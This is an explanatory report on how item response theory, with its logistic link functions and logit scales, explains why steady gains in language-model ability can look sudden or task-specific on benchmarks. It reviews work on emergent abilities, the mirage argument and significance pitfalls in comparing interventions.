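# Item response curves and why training interventions can look sudden or task-specific

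## Latent ability, test items and link functions

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for test results. In these models, the probability of a correct answer depends on both the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Psychologists and educational researchers developed the theory in the twentieth century to score examinations, and researchers now also apply it to language models.

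In item response theory, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy does not represent the same amount of improvement at 0.5% as at 50%. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a language model (trains it further) on a new collection of worked solutions, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 75% on one benchmark and from 0.5% to 1.5% on another. Most readers would conclude from the gains of 25 points and 1 point that the training was specific to the first kind of task. They could be right, but the difference in percentage points is not enough to show it.

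### Items, ability and difficulty

An item is one scored question or task in a benchmark, such as a multiple-choice question or a programming problem. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treated 11 well-known benchmarks as a pool of 41,871 items and fitted one item response model to the answers of 12 language models.

Latent ability, written θ, is the unobserved quantity that the theory assumes drives a test-taker's success on all the items. Researchers infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers, along with the properties of the items, in a step called calibration. An item's main property is its difficulty, b, which is measured on the same scale as ability. Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, compare the test-taker to a hurdler. Ability is the height the runner can manage, and difficulty is the height of the hurdle. When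 the two are equal, the runner clears the hurdle half the time. The lower the hurdle is relative to the runner's ability, the more likely the runner is to clear it, but the runner can still trip on a low hurdle or clear a high one.

A person's probability of answering a particular question correctly is hard to measure directly, because the person cannot see the same question fresh more than once. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, notes that a language model can attempt a question afresh many times if it keeps no memory between attempts and picks its words with some randomness. The share of correct answers then estimates the probability. Most benchmark runs record only one attempt per item, scored 1 or 0.

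### Three logistic models

Item response models relate ability to the probability of success with an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Bürkner (2019) explains in *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* that a straight line fails because it can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. For example, if every unit of ability added 25 percentage points, a test-taker three units above the 50% mark would have a 125% chance of success.

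The one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where P is the probability of a correct answer. With θ = 1 and b = 0 this gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.73. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so θ = 4 and b = 3 give 0.73 too. The zero of the scale is a convention.

The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how steeply success on the item rises with ability near its difficulty:

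P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2 and the same ability and difficulty as before, P is 0.88. Higher discrimination raises the probability only for test-takers above the difficulty. For a test-taker one unit below it, raising a from 1 to 2 cuts the probability from 0.27 to 0.12. The curve's steepest slope is a/4, so near the difficulty a rise of 0.1 in ability increases the probability by about 2.5 percentage points when a = 1 and about 5 when a = 2.

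Multiple-choice items need one more parameter, because a test-taker who knows nothing still gets some of them right. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If weak test-takers guess at random among four answer options, c is about 0.25. The probability in the example then becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88, or 0.91. The floor also changes the meaning of difficulty, because the probability at θ = b is now halfway between the floor and 1, here 62.5%, rather than 50%.

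Zhou and colleagues also give each item a ceiling, for questions that even very strong models sometimes miss. Notation varies between authors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, write d + aθ instead of a(θ − b), so the difficulty is −d/a. Bürkner uses easiness, which is difficulty with its sign reversed.

Plotting any of these formulas against ability gives an item curve. The average of the item curves in a benchmark is its benchmark curve. Someone reading accuracy scores sees only a few points on this curve.

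### The probit alternative

Nothing forces the S-shape to be logistic. Models that use the normal distribution are older, and Chen and colleagues trace them to work by Lawley in 1943 and 1944. The two-parameter version, the probit model, is

P = Φ(a(θ − b))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With a = 1 and ability one unit above difficulty, this gives 0.84, against 0.73 for the logistic model. Most of that gap is only a difference of units. A logistic curve with a = 1.7 gives 0.85 at the same point, and after such a rescaling the two curves never differ by more than about 0.01.

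*Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) says that the two models usually give very similar results and that the choice between them is a matter of computational convenience. The logistic form has become more common, partly because it has a simple closed formula and translates into odds.

When success is unlikely, the curves differ more in relative terms than that 0.01 suggests. Three units below an item's difficulty, the probit model with a = 1 predicts success 0.13% of the time and the rescaled logistic model 0.61%, more than four times as often. This difference matters for benchmarks on which models score close to zero, and it is one reason to ask whether the ability scale has equal units.

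### Links, odds and logits

*Generalised Linear Models*, a set of lecture notes on the family of models that includes the Rasch model, defines the response function as the map from the predictor, here a(θ − b), to the expected outcome, here the success probability. The link function is the inverse of the response function.

Psychometric writing uses the term "link function" more loosely. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) uses it for the map from ability to probability, as does Stanford AIMS Lab. *A Definition of a Heywood Case in Item Response Theory* uses it for both that map and its inverse within two paragraphs.

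From here on, this report follows statisticians in using "link function" for the function that maps success probability to the ability scale, and "response function" for its inverse. "A logit link" and "a logistic curve" therefore describe the same model. If an item has a guessing floor c, the link applies to (P − c) / (1 − c), where P is the success probability.

The logistic curve's link function is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, P / (1 − P).

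| Success probability | Odds of success | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.29 |
| 1.5% | about 1 to 66 | −4.18 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

In the Rasch model, the logit of success is ability minus difficulty, θ − b, so ability is measured in logits. A fixed difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. If one language model is 1.10 logits above another, its odds of success are three times as high on both easy and very hard items. In the two-parameter model, the difference in logits is the difference in ability multiplied by the item's discrimination, a, so the factor varies with discrimination.

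In logits, the fine-tuned model's rise from 50% to 75% is a gain of 1.10, and its rise from 0.5% to 1.5% is a gain of 1.11. If each benchmark consisted of equally hard items with a = 1 and no guessing, these gains would reflect practically the same improvement. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so nobody can convert a benchmark score to logits this directly. Also, on a benchmark of 200 items, going from 0.5% to 1.5% means going from one correct answer to three, which is too small a change to support any firm conclusion. Still, unequal gains in percentage points don't by themselves show that the training was task-specific.

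### What the models assume

Everything so far depends on three assumptions, and benchmarks can break each of them.

One assumption is that a single dimension of ability is enough. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding will beat a rival on some items and trail it on others, and no single θ can reproduce that. Zhou and colleagues adopt the assumption for all 11 of their benchmarks, which include mathematics, code and Chinese factual questions, because earlier studies found that it generally holds for language models. Their own sample of 12 models is small for detecting a second dimension. If there are two dimensions, an intervention could raise one without changing the other, and the simple reading of the 25-point and 1-point gains would then be correct.

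Local independence assumes that, for a given ability, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. If a test-taker has a 0.7 chance on one item and a 0.5 chance on another, independence implies a 0.35 chance of getting both right. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, benchmarks usually violate this assumption by including several questions on the same reading passage or items that share a prompt template. A model that misreads a passage can get all the questions about it wrong.

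Item response models also assume monotonicity, which means that an item's curve never falls as ability rises. A wrong answer key can break this assumption, because stronger models then miss the item more often. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks for items whose results conflicted with the rest of the test. Human experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious items in a benchmark were faulty. So the assumption fails for some items in widely used benchmarks, but researchers can detect these failures and often repair them.

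### Interventions and ability shifts

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model or to its use: new training data, fine-tuning, a different prompting method. The ability shift, δ, is the change in latent ability that it causes. The accuracy gain is the change in the percentage of items answered correctly. For one item, with R standing for the response function and no guessing floor, the expected gain is

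R(a(θ + δ − b)) − R(a(θ − b))

The gain therefore depends on the model's starting ability and the item, as well as on δ. An effect is general if one value of δ accounts for the change on every item. It is item-specific to the extent that success on some item changes by more or less than δ predicts. For example, if the answers to 40 test items leak into the new training data, success on those items will jump with no matching change elsewhere.

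In the regression framework that Bürkner describes, the intervention is added to the predictor as a variable equal to 0 before training and 1 after. The distinction corresponds to whether this variable's coefficient is the same for all items or varies between them.

### Emergence and apparent emergence

The same question arises when model size changes instead of the benchmark. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. As scale increases, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. For example, on an arithmetic benchmark with three-digit addition and subtraction, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

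Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, identified two defining features of emergent abilities from this and related work: sharpness, meaning that an ability seems to go instantly from absent to present, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody foresaw the scale at which it would appear.

Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it gives no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, although other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. These cases differ on an ability scale because a flat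 stretch of the item curve can hide a benefit but cannot turn it into a loss. If accuracy really fell in the small models, fine-tuning either lowered their ability or had an item-specific effect.

In this report, apparent emergence means a sudden-looking change in scores produced by a gradual change in ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example. A hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a fixed threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1. A logistic item curve is a smooth version of this threshold, and it approaches a step as discrimination increases. Schaeffer and colleagues speak of apparent emergent abilities in a closely related sense, for jumps caused by the choice of scoring rule, such as giving credit only when every digit of an answer is right.

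Calling a jump merely apparent implies that the underlying ability did not jump, which may be false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, attributes some reported cases to the choice of metric but cites others in which continuous measures and a model's internal representations also change sharply during training. Researchers also disagree about what counts as emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, find that the 2022 definition is the most widely used but prefer a stricter one from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, which requires a new internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. Under that definition, a sudden jump in the curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

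## How a steady rise in ability looks sudden on a benchmark

Suppose a developer trains a series of language models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and ability rises by the same number of logits at every step. (Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.) A benchmark score can still stay near zero for several models and then rise sharply. How sudden the rise looks depends on the items, the scoring rule and the gaps between models.

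### The width of the transition

Take a single item with no guessing floor. The model succeeds 10% of the time where the logit, a(θ − b), equals −2.197, and 90% of the time where it equals 2.197. To get from one point to the other, ability has to rise by

2 × 2.197 / a = 4.39 / a logits.

Difficulty has dropped out, so the width depends only on discrimination.

To convert this to compute, let k be the number of logits that ability gains with each tenfold increase. The transition then takes 4.39 / (ak) factors of ten. With a = 1 and k = 1, the developer needs about 25,000 times as much compute, so the change would look gradual. With k = 2, the developer needs about 160 times as much. If the item also has a discrimination of 2, about 13 times is enough, and a developer who trains one model per factor of ten would see answers to the item go from usually wrong to usually right in little more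 than one step.

The same curve produces the flat stretch before the rise. With a = 1, going from 0.1% to 10% takes 4.71 logits, slightly more than going from 10% to 90%. But the first gain covers only about ten percentage points of the chart, so readers see a plateau and then a sudden rise.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give the most direct evidence that ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. They fitted item response models to 37,682 questions and 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. On all ten of their benchmarks, estimated ability followed a straight line against log compute. They fitted the line only to the finished model of each size, and the largest had 1 billion parameters, so the result covers only small models. The line could also bend if they had used a link function other than the logistic.

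How sudden a rise looks also depends on the horizontal axis. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a benchmark score can climb very gradually against compute and more abruptly against the logarithm of compute. For the item with a = 1 and k = 1, the flat start disappears on a linear compute axis, where success rises fastest at the beginning and then more slowly.

### Items of unequal difficulty

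A benchmark curve is an average of item curves, and items of different difficulty make their transitions at different abilities. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and all items have the same discrimination, the benchmark curve's 10%-to-90% width is approximately

2.56 × √((1.7 / a)² + s²) logits.

The formula comes from replacing each logistic curve with the probit curve that nearly matches it. Averaging probit curves over normally distributed difficulties gives another probit curve, whose squared width is the sum of the squared widths of an item's curve and the difficulty distribution. The 2.56 is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a standard normal distribution.

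With a = 1, the width is 4.4 logits when all items are equally hard, 5.1 when s is 1 and 8.8 when s is 3. If ability rises by two logits for each tenfold increase in compute, a spread of 3 logits means the transition requires about a 25,000-fold increase in compute instead of a 160-fold one. Higher discrimination would narrow the transition only slightly, because a spread of 3 logits would leave it 7.7 logits wide even if every item were a perfect step.

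So progress on a benchmark looks sudden when its items discriminate sharply and are about equally hard. Four-digit addition problems plausibly come close to meeting both conditions, since the same method solves them all. A broad exam should not, so it is surprising that MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, is one of the standard examples of emergence.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and whole benchmarks on one capability scale and gives each benchmark a slope, which the paper interprets as reflecting how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. By the formula above, the slope also depends on the items' discrimination, so a steep benchmark may have items of similar difficulty, items with high discrimination, or both.

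Truong and colleagues measured small spreads, with standard deviations of 0.19 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 0.55 on ARC Challenge (science questions). Even the larger spread would widen the transition by only 5% at a = 1, but by about 40% at a = 3, because the effect depends on the size of the spread relative to 1.7/a. These spreads come from a model of answer probabilities rather than of right and wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with a spread of 3 logits on a scored test.

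### Answers that must be right in every part

Many tasks give credit only if the whole answer matches the expected text. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and one wrong token means no credit. This scoring rule adds a second nonlinearity to that of the item curve.

Let each token be correct with probability σ(θ), where σ is the logistic response function and the difficulty is zero. If an answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, the probability of an exact match is σ(θ)¹⁰.

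| Ability (θ) | Success per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 83% |

Per-token success gains 15 points, then 7, then 3. Exact-match success gains 24, then 33, then 22. Ability rises by one logit each time.

Requiring an exact match on a ten-token answer mainly shifts the curve to the right, moving its halfway point by 2.6 logits. It also brings the lower tail much closer to zero. At θ = 0 the model gets half its tokens right but only about one answer in a thousand, and at θ = −1 it gets 27% of its tokens right and about two answers in a million. Exact matching also makes the curve steeper, as people often say, but only slightly. The ten-token curve goes from 10% to 90% over 3.2 logits instead of 4.4, and no number of tokens brings the width below 3.1.

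Treating errors as independent is a simplification. When adding numbers, a model that drops a carry may get several digits wrong together. If errors cluster like this, whole answers are right more often than the formula predicts, and answer length has a weaker effect.

### Guessing, small test sets and missing models

A guessing floor makes early progress hard to detect. On four-option items with a = 1, a model three logits below the items' difficulty has an expected score of 28.6%, while guessing gives 25%. With 100 items, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a score of 28.6% doesn't distinguish the model from one that guesses. It would take around 600 items to put the expected score two standard errors above chance.

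Exact-match tests have no such floor, but small test sets also fail to detect low levels of ability. A model that gets 60% of its tokens right will match a ten-token answer 0.6% of the time. On a test of 100 items, it is more likely than not to score zero.

Large gaps in size between the tested models also make a steady rise in ability look sudden. The four GPT-3 models that outside researchers could query in March 2023 had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Suppose ability rises by two logits per tenfold increase in parameters. If the 6.7-billion-parameter model has a 20% chance of solving an item with a = 1, the largest model has an 81% chance, and there is no model between them to show the intermediate success rates.

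### The mirage argument

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues combined compounding, small test sets and sparse model sizes into a general challenge to emergence. Their model starts from the loss per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the correct token. They assume that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N / c)^(−β)

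with c and β as positive constants. The probability of a correct token is exp(−loss), so the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is exp(−L × loss).

Under this formula, success reaches 10% when L × loss falls to 2.30 and 90% when it falls to 0.105, so the loss has to fall by a factor of 22 between those points, whatever the length of the answer. On a logarithmic axis of model size, longer answers therefore shift the rise to larger models without making it steeper. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, a five-token answer needs about 210 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. Over a fixed range of model sizes, the short answer's curve may start halfway up, while the long answer's curve starts nearly flat and then rises.

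The researchers tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, the models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that need to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance by exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

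For other model families, only published results were available. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, has 39 preferred scoring rules. Only four of these appeared in Jason Wei's hand-annotated list of claimed emergent abilities. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model's most probable option is right, accounted for over 92% of the cases. This points to scoring as a cause. But common rules will turn up often in any list, so this share would be more informative next to the share of all BIG-Bench results that use the same two rules.

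The researchers could check this more closely with Google's LaMDA models, because BIG-Bench had published their outputs. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence when scored by multiple-choice grade. When they rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

They also created jumps deliberately. They trained small image-compressing networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly as size increased.

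These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce apparent emergence, and that it did so in the GPT-3 arithmetic tests, but not that every reported jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues claim this only for some earlier reports, and they leave open the possibility that large language models have emergent abilities.

### Continuous scores are curved too

The replacement scores also distort changes in ability. Token edit distance is roughly linear in the per-token error rate, but that error rate is itself an S-shaped function of ability. In the table above, ability rises steadily, but token edit distance would show progress slowing down where exact match shows a surge.

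The Brier score has the same problem. For a binary outcome it is (1 − p)², where p is the probability assigned to the right answer. If p follows a logistic curve, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over 3.7 logits, a narrower range than p takes to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score removes the all-or-nothing step and much of the sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the curvature.

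When success is unlikely, log probability tracks ability better than accuracy does. The logarithm of p rises by almost one unit per logit of ability, so its curve is nearly straight where the accuracy curve is flat. It flattens when success is nearly certain.

A smooth score can also fail to measure the ability being tested. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so a digit-by-digit distance rates them equally, though 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. Steady improvement on such a score may have little to do with learning to add.

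### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offer the most substantial evidence against the idea that scoring alone explains sudden jumps in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores against pretraining loss, the average loss per token on the training text, instead of size or compute. Models with the same loss performed alike regardless of size.

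On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, the Chinese examination set C-Eval, the school mathematics set GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement doesn't reflect any ability to answer the questions. On four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. The score can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without any knowledge of the questions,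 and only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge.

Du and colleagues apply this argument to the LaMDA result. If the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options, as they suspect, then only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models becoming less overconfident. This objection is good and considerably weakens the LaMDA evidence, but it doesn't affect the GPT-3 arithmetic tests, which used no Brier scores.

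The curvature of the correct-option probability probably doesn't explain the flat stretch. Suppose a model gives three wrong options the same logit and the right option a logit m higher. The probability of the right option is then e^m / (e^m + 3), which is 25% at m = 0 and already 35% at m = 0.5, so the curve is not flat near 25%. If the probability stayed near 25%, the models had learned almost nothing that separated right options from wrong ones.

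But item response theory also predicts a flat stretch like this for items that are far too hard. When ability rises from eight logits below an item's difficulty to six below, expected success on a four-option item goes from 25.03% to 25.19%. This explanation requires progress only on easier items, not hidden progress on the hard one, and scores on the eight easier test sets were improving throughout. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty separates the two groups of tasks. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the scoring rule as the cause, but much weaker evidence against a gradual rise in ability.

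They describe the relation as a function that is exactly zero above the threshold. A logistic curve with a long lower tail would look similar. MMLU has 14,042 questions, enough to detect a score about 0.7 points above chance. A model reaches that score when its ability is roughly 4.6 logits below the difficulty of a typical item. Fitting both curves to the scores just before the threshold could therefore help decide between them.

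The shared value of 2.2 is harder to explain by difficulty alone, because the four test sets would have to be about equally hard. But GSM8K and its translation contain the same problems, and MMLU and C-Eval are similar exams, so the coincidence is closer to two test sets matching than four.

### Flat scores made of moving parts

A benchmark's total score can stay flat while performance on its individual questions changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted MMLU questions into ten difficulty groups and scored 56 models with a variant of the Brier score that uses only the probability assigned to the correct option. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These changes roughly cancelled out until both groups were improving,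 at which point total performance rose sharply. The rise stayed sharp on MMLU and an arithmetic task under this continuous score, but the curve for a set of questions in Persian became smooth.

One of the hard MMLU questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of only 18% to the correct option and 29% to the one that would be right without the "doesn't". They did worse than the 25% expected from guessing because they had learned enough to favor the wrong option. Success on an item like this can fall as ability rises. Ordinary item curves never fall with ability, so they can't reproduce this pattern from a steady rise in ability.

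It is less clear how much of the wider pattern is real. Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well small models did on them, then plotted those same models' results. The smallest models spread their probability almost evenly, so all groups start close together. As models become more confident, they do well on some questions and badly on others, partly by chance, and the sorting turns these chance differences into a gap between the easy and hard groups. The larger models had no part in the sorting, so the chance differences don't carry over to them and the groups move back towards each other. This alone could create part of the rise and fall. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would settle how much of the pattern is real.

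### Differences between training runs

Charts of emergent abilities usually show one model per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had mostly learned to handle longer numbers and one that had mostly failed.

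The most common result jumped at a certain model size, while the average result and the share of models above 20% accuracy rose much more gradually. A researcher with one run per size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on luck. The clusters appeared abruptly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded.

They found a similar split on MMLU. They reset the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values, then continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around or above chance. A model three times as large needed less MMLU data.

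Accuracy scores can form two clusters even when ability does not. If ability is normally distributed across seeds and the items are equally hard, a logistic curve can produce two peaks in accuracy, one near 0% and one near 100%, once the standard deviation of ability exceeds 1.4 logits. Zhao and colleagues also found the clusters in continuous losses. This is stronger evidence for two clusters of ability, because the same distortion appears in the loss on a single answer only when the standard deviation exceeds 2 logits. The training loss, however, had one smooth peak across seeds.

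If the clusters are real, an individual model does jump, and the probability of the jump changes gradually with scale. Averaging over seeds would then give a smooth curve that doesn't match any individual model. The evidence comes from small models and partly reset ones, because training a frontier model 80 times would be too expensive.

### What a real jump in ability would look like

If ability rises steadily with compute, accuracy starts to climb later on harder items. When ability rises by k logits for each tenfold increase in compute, two items 3 logits apart in difficulty reach 50% at compute levels that differ by a factor of 10^(3/k), or about 32 when k = 2. A jump in ability would instead move items of many difficulties off their trends at the same time, each by the same number of logits after adjusting for discrimination.

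The table shows three items with a = 1 and no guessing floor. On the existing trend, the next model should gain half a logit, and a real jump adds two more logits to that.

| Item difficulty | Current model | Next model, on trend | Next model, after a jump in ability | Next model, if only the hard item jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 92% | 62% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 38% | 38% |

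We can tell a jump in ability from a change specific to the hard item only by also checking easier items, as long as they aren't so easy that nearly every model gets them right. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparing items of different difficulty in this way, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

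MMLU's format problem comes close to the pattern in the table. A model that can't return a valid option fails easy and hard questions alike, and once it learns to return one, its accuracy on all of them rises together. This may be why scores on a test as broad as MMLU can rise so sharply. But the model has improved at following a format, and an item response model would represent that more accurately as a separate dimension than as a leap in knowledge or reasoning.

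Lubana and colleagues' definition of emergence requires several tasks to improve sharply at the same time, as the model learns some structure that the tasks share. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words can go together. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its success at matching subjects and objects with permitted verbs went from almost zero to almost perfect. The loss on every task dropped at the same point, and soon afterwards the model improved abruptly at unscrambling sentences and at building sentences from given words. Because the loss dropped too, scoring can't be the whole explanation. The researchers designed the tasks to share a grammar, so the experiment shows that such jumps can happen, but not how common they are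 in models trained on ordinary text.

Agreement between several measures is weaker evidence when they all depend on one scoring rule. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Across five seeds, several statistics changed abruptly at around step 250 while the loss fell smoothly. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong take the shared timing as evidence of a real reorganisation. But they counted a word as correct only if it appeared in the training text, so every character had to be right. This is exact matching again, and under it, longer words become common later and more abruptly than short ones as success per character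 rises smoothly. All the statistics also come from the same lists of correct and incorrect words, so their shared timing is weaker evidence than it seems.

Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into easy and hard questions, estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy ones alone, and used it to predict how scores on the hard ones would grow with compute. The predictions generally followed the real curves closely, and ability estimated on ARC Easy also predicted the curve for ARC Challenge. If scores on the hard questions had jumped independently of ability on the easy ones, these predictions would have failed. However, the researchers had already calibrated the hard questions on other models of the same sizes, trained on different data. The test therefore shows that one steadily rising ability can describe performance on both easy and hard questions in models of up to 1 billion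 parameters, but not that anyone could have predicted a jump before the first model made it.

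## How one ability gain yields unequal benchmark gains

The curvature that makes steady progress look sudden also distorts comparisons between interventions, as in the opening example of the 25-point and 1-point gains.

### The accuracy gain formula

With a logistic curve and no guessing floor, the earlier formula for the accuracy gain becomes

σ(a(θ + δ − b)) − σ(a(θ − b))

We don't need to know θ and b separately, because the starting probability p already reflects the distance between them. The shift multiplies the odds of success by exp(aδ), so the new probability is

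p × exp(aδ) / (1 − p + p × exp(aδ)).

For small shifts there is a simpler approximation. The slope of the item curve is a × p(1 − p), so the gain is roughly

aδp(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at p = 0% and p = 100%. At 1% or 99% it is 0.0099, so a small gain in ability adds about 1/25 as much accuracy as it does at 50%.

A shift of one logit multiplies the odds of success by 2.72. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, this nearly triples its success rate, but only to 2.7%. The same shift removes almost two thirds of the failures of a model that succeeds 99% of the time, but adds less than one percentage point to its success rate.

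The approximation treats the curve as a straight line, which is too crude for a shift of a whole logit. With a = 1, it predicts a gain of 10.5 points from a starting point of either 11.9% or 88.1%. The true gains are 15.0 and 7.2 points, respectively, because the curve steepens up to 50% and flattens after it. A shift produces its largest gain when the success rate starts as far below 50% as it ends above it. For a one-logit shift, this is from 37.8% to 62.2%.

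Medical statisticians see the same effect in clinical trials. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) describes a treatment that lowers the log odds of a bad outcome by 1 for every patient. This cuts a 50% risk by 23 percentage points but a 27% risk by only 15.

### "Works on three of five tasks"

Suppose an intervention raises a model's ability by one logit, and a researcher tests it on five benchmarks. Each benchmark has 200 independent, equally hard items with a = 1 and no guessing. The p-values come from an unpaired test of two proportions, applied to the expected scores.

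| Benchmark | Before | After | Accuracy gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points | 0.10 |
| Hard | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 points | 0.0001 |
| Medium | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points | below 0.0001 |
| Easy | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 0.009 |
| Very easy | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 0.31 |

The ability shift was the same on all five benchmarks, but only the middle three gains are significant at the 5% level. The researcher would probably report that the intervention works on three of five tasks, and might then explain what those three have in common. An 80% chance of detecting the shift requires about 60 items on the medium benchmark, about 570 on the very hard one and about 1,500 on the very easy one.

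The list of three could also change if the researcher repeated the experiment with fresh items, because the easy benchmark would miss significance about a quarter of the time.

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *the difference* (2005) that it is a mistake to conclude that two effects differ just because one is statistically significant and the other is not. In the example, the gain is significant on the easy benchmark but not on the very hard one, yet the two gains do not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.19).

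The usual remedy is to test the difference directly, but doing this in percentage points can be even more misleading. The gain on the medium benchmark exceeds the gain on the very easy one by 23 points, which a test would easily detect. The researcher would then find a significant interaction between intervention and benchmark, even though that interaction is removable and disappears on the logit scale.

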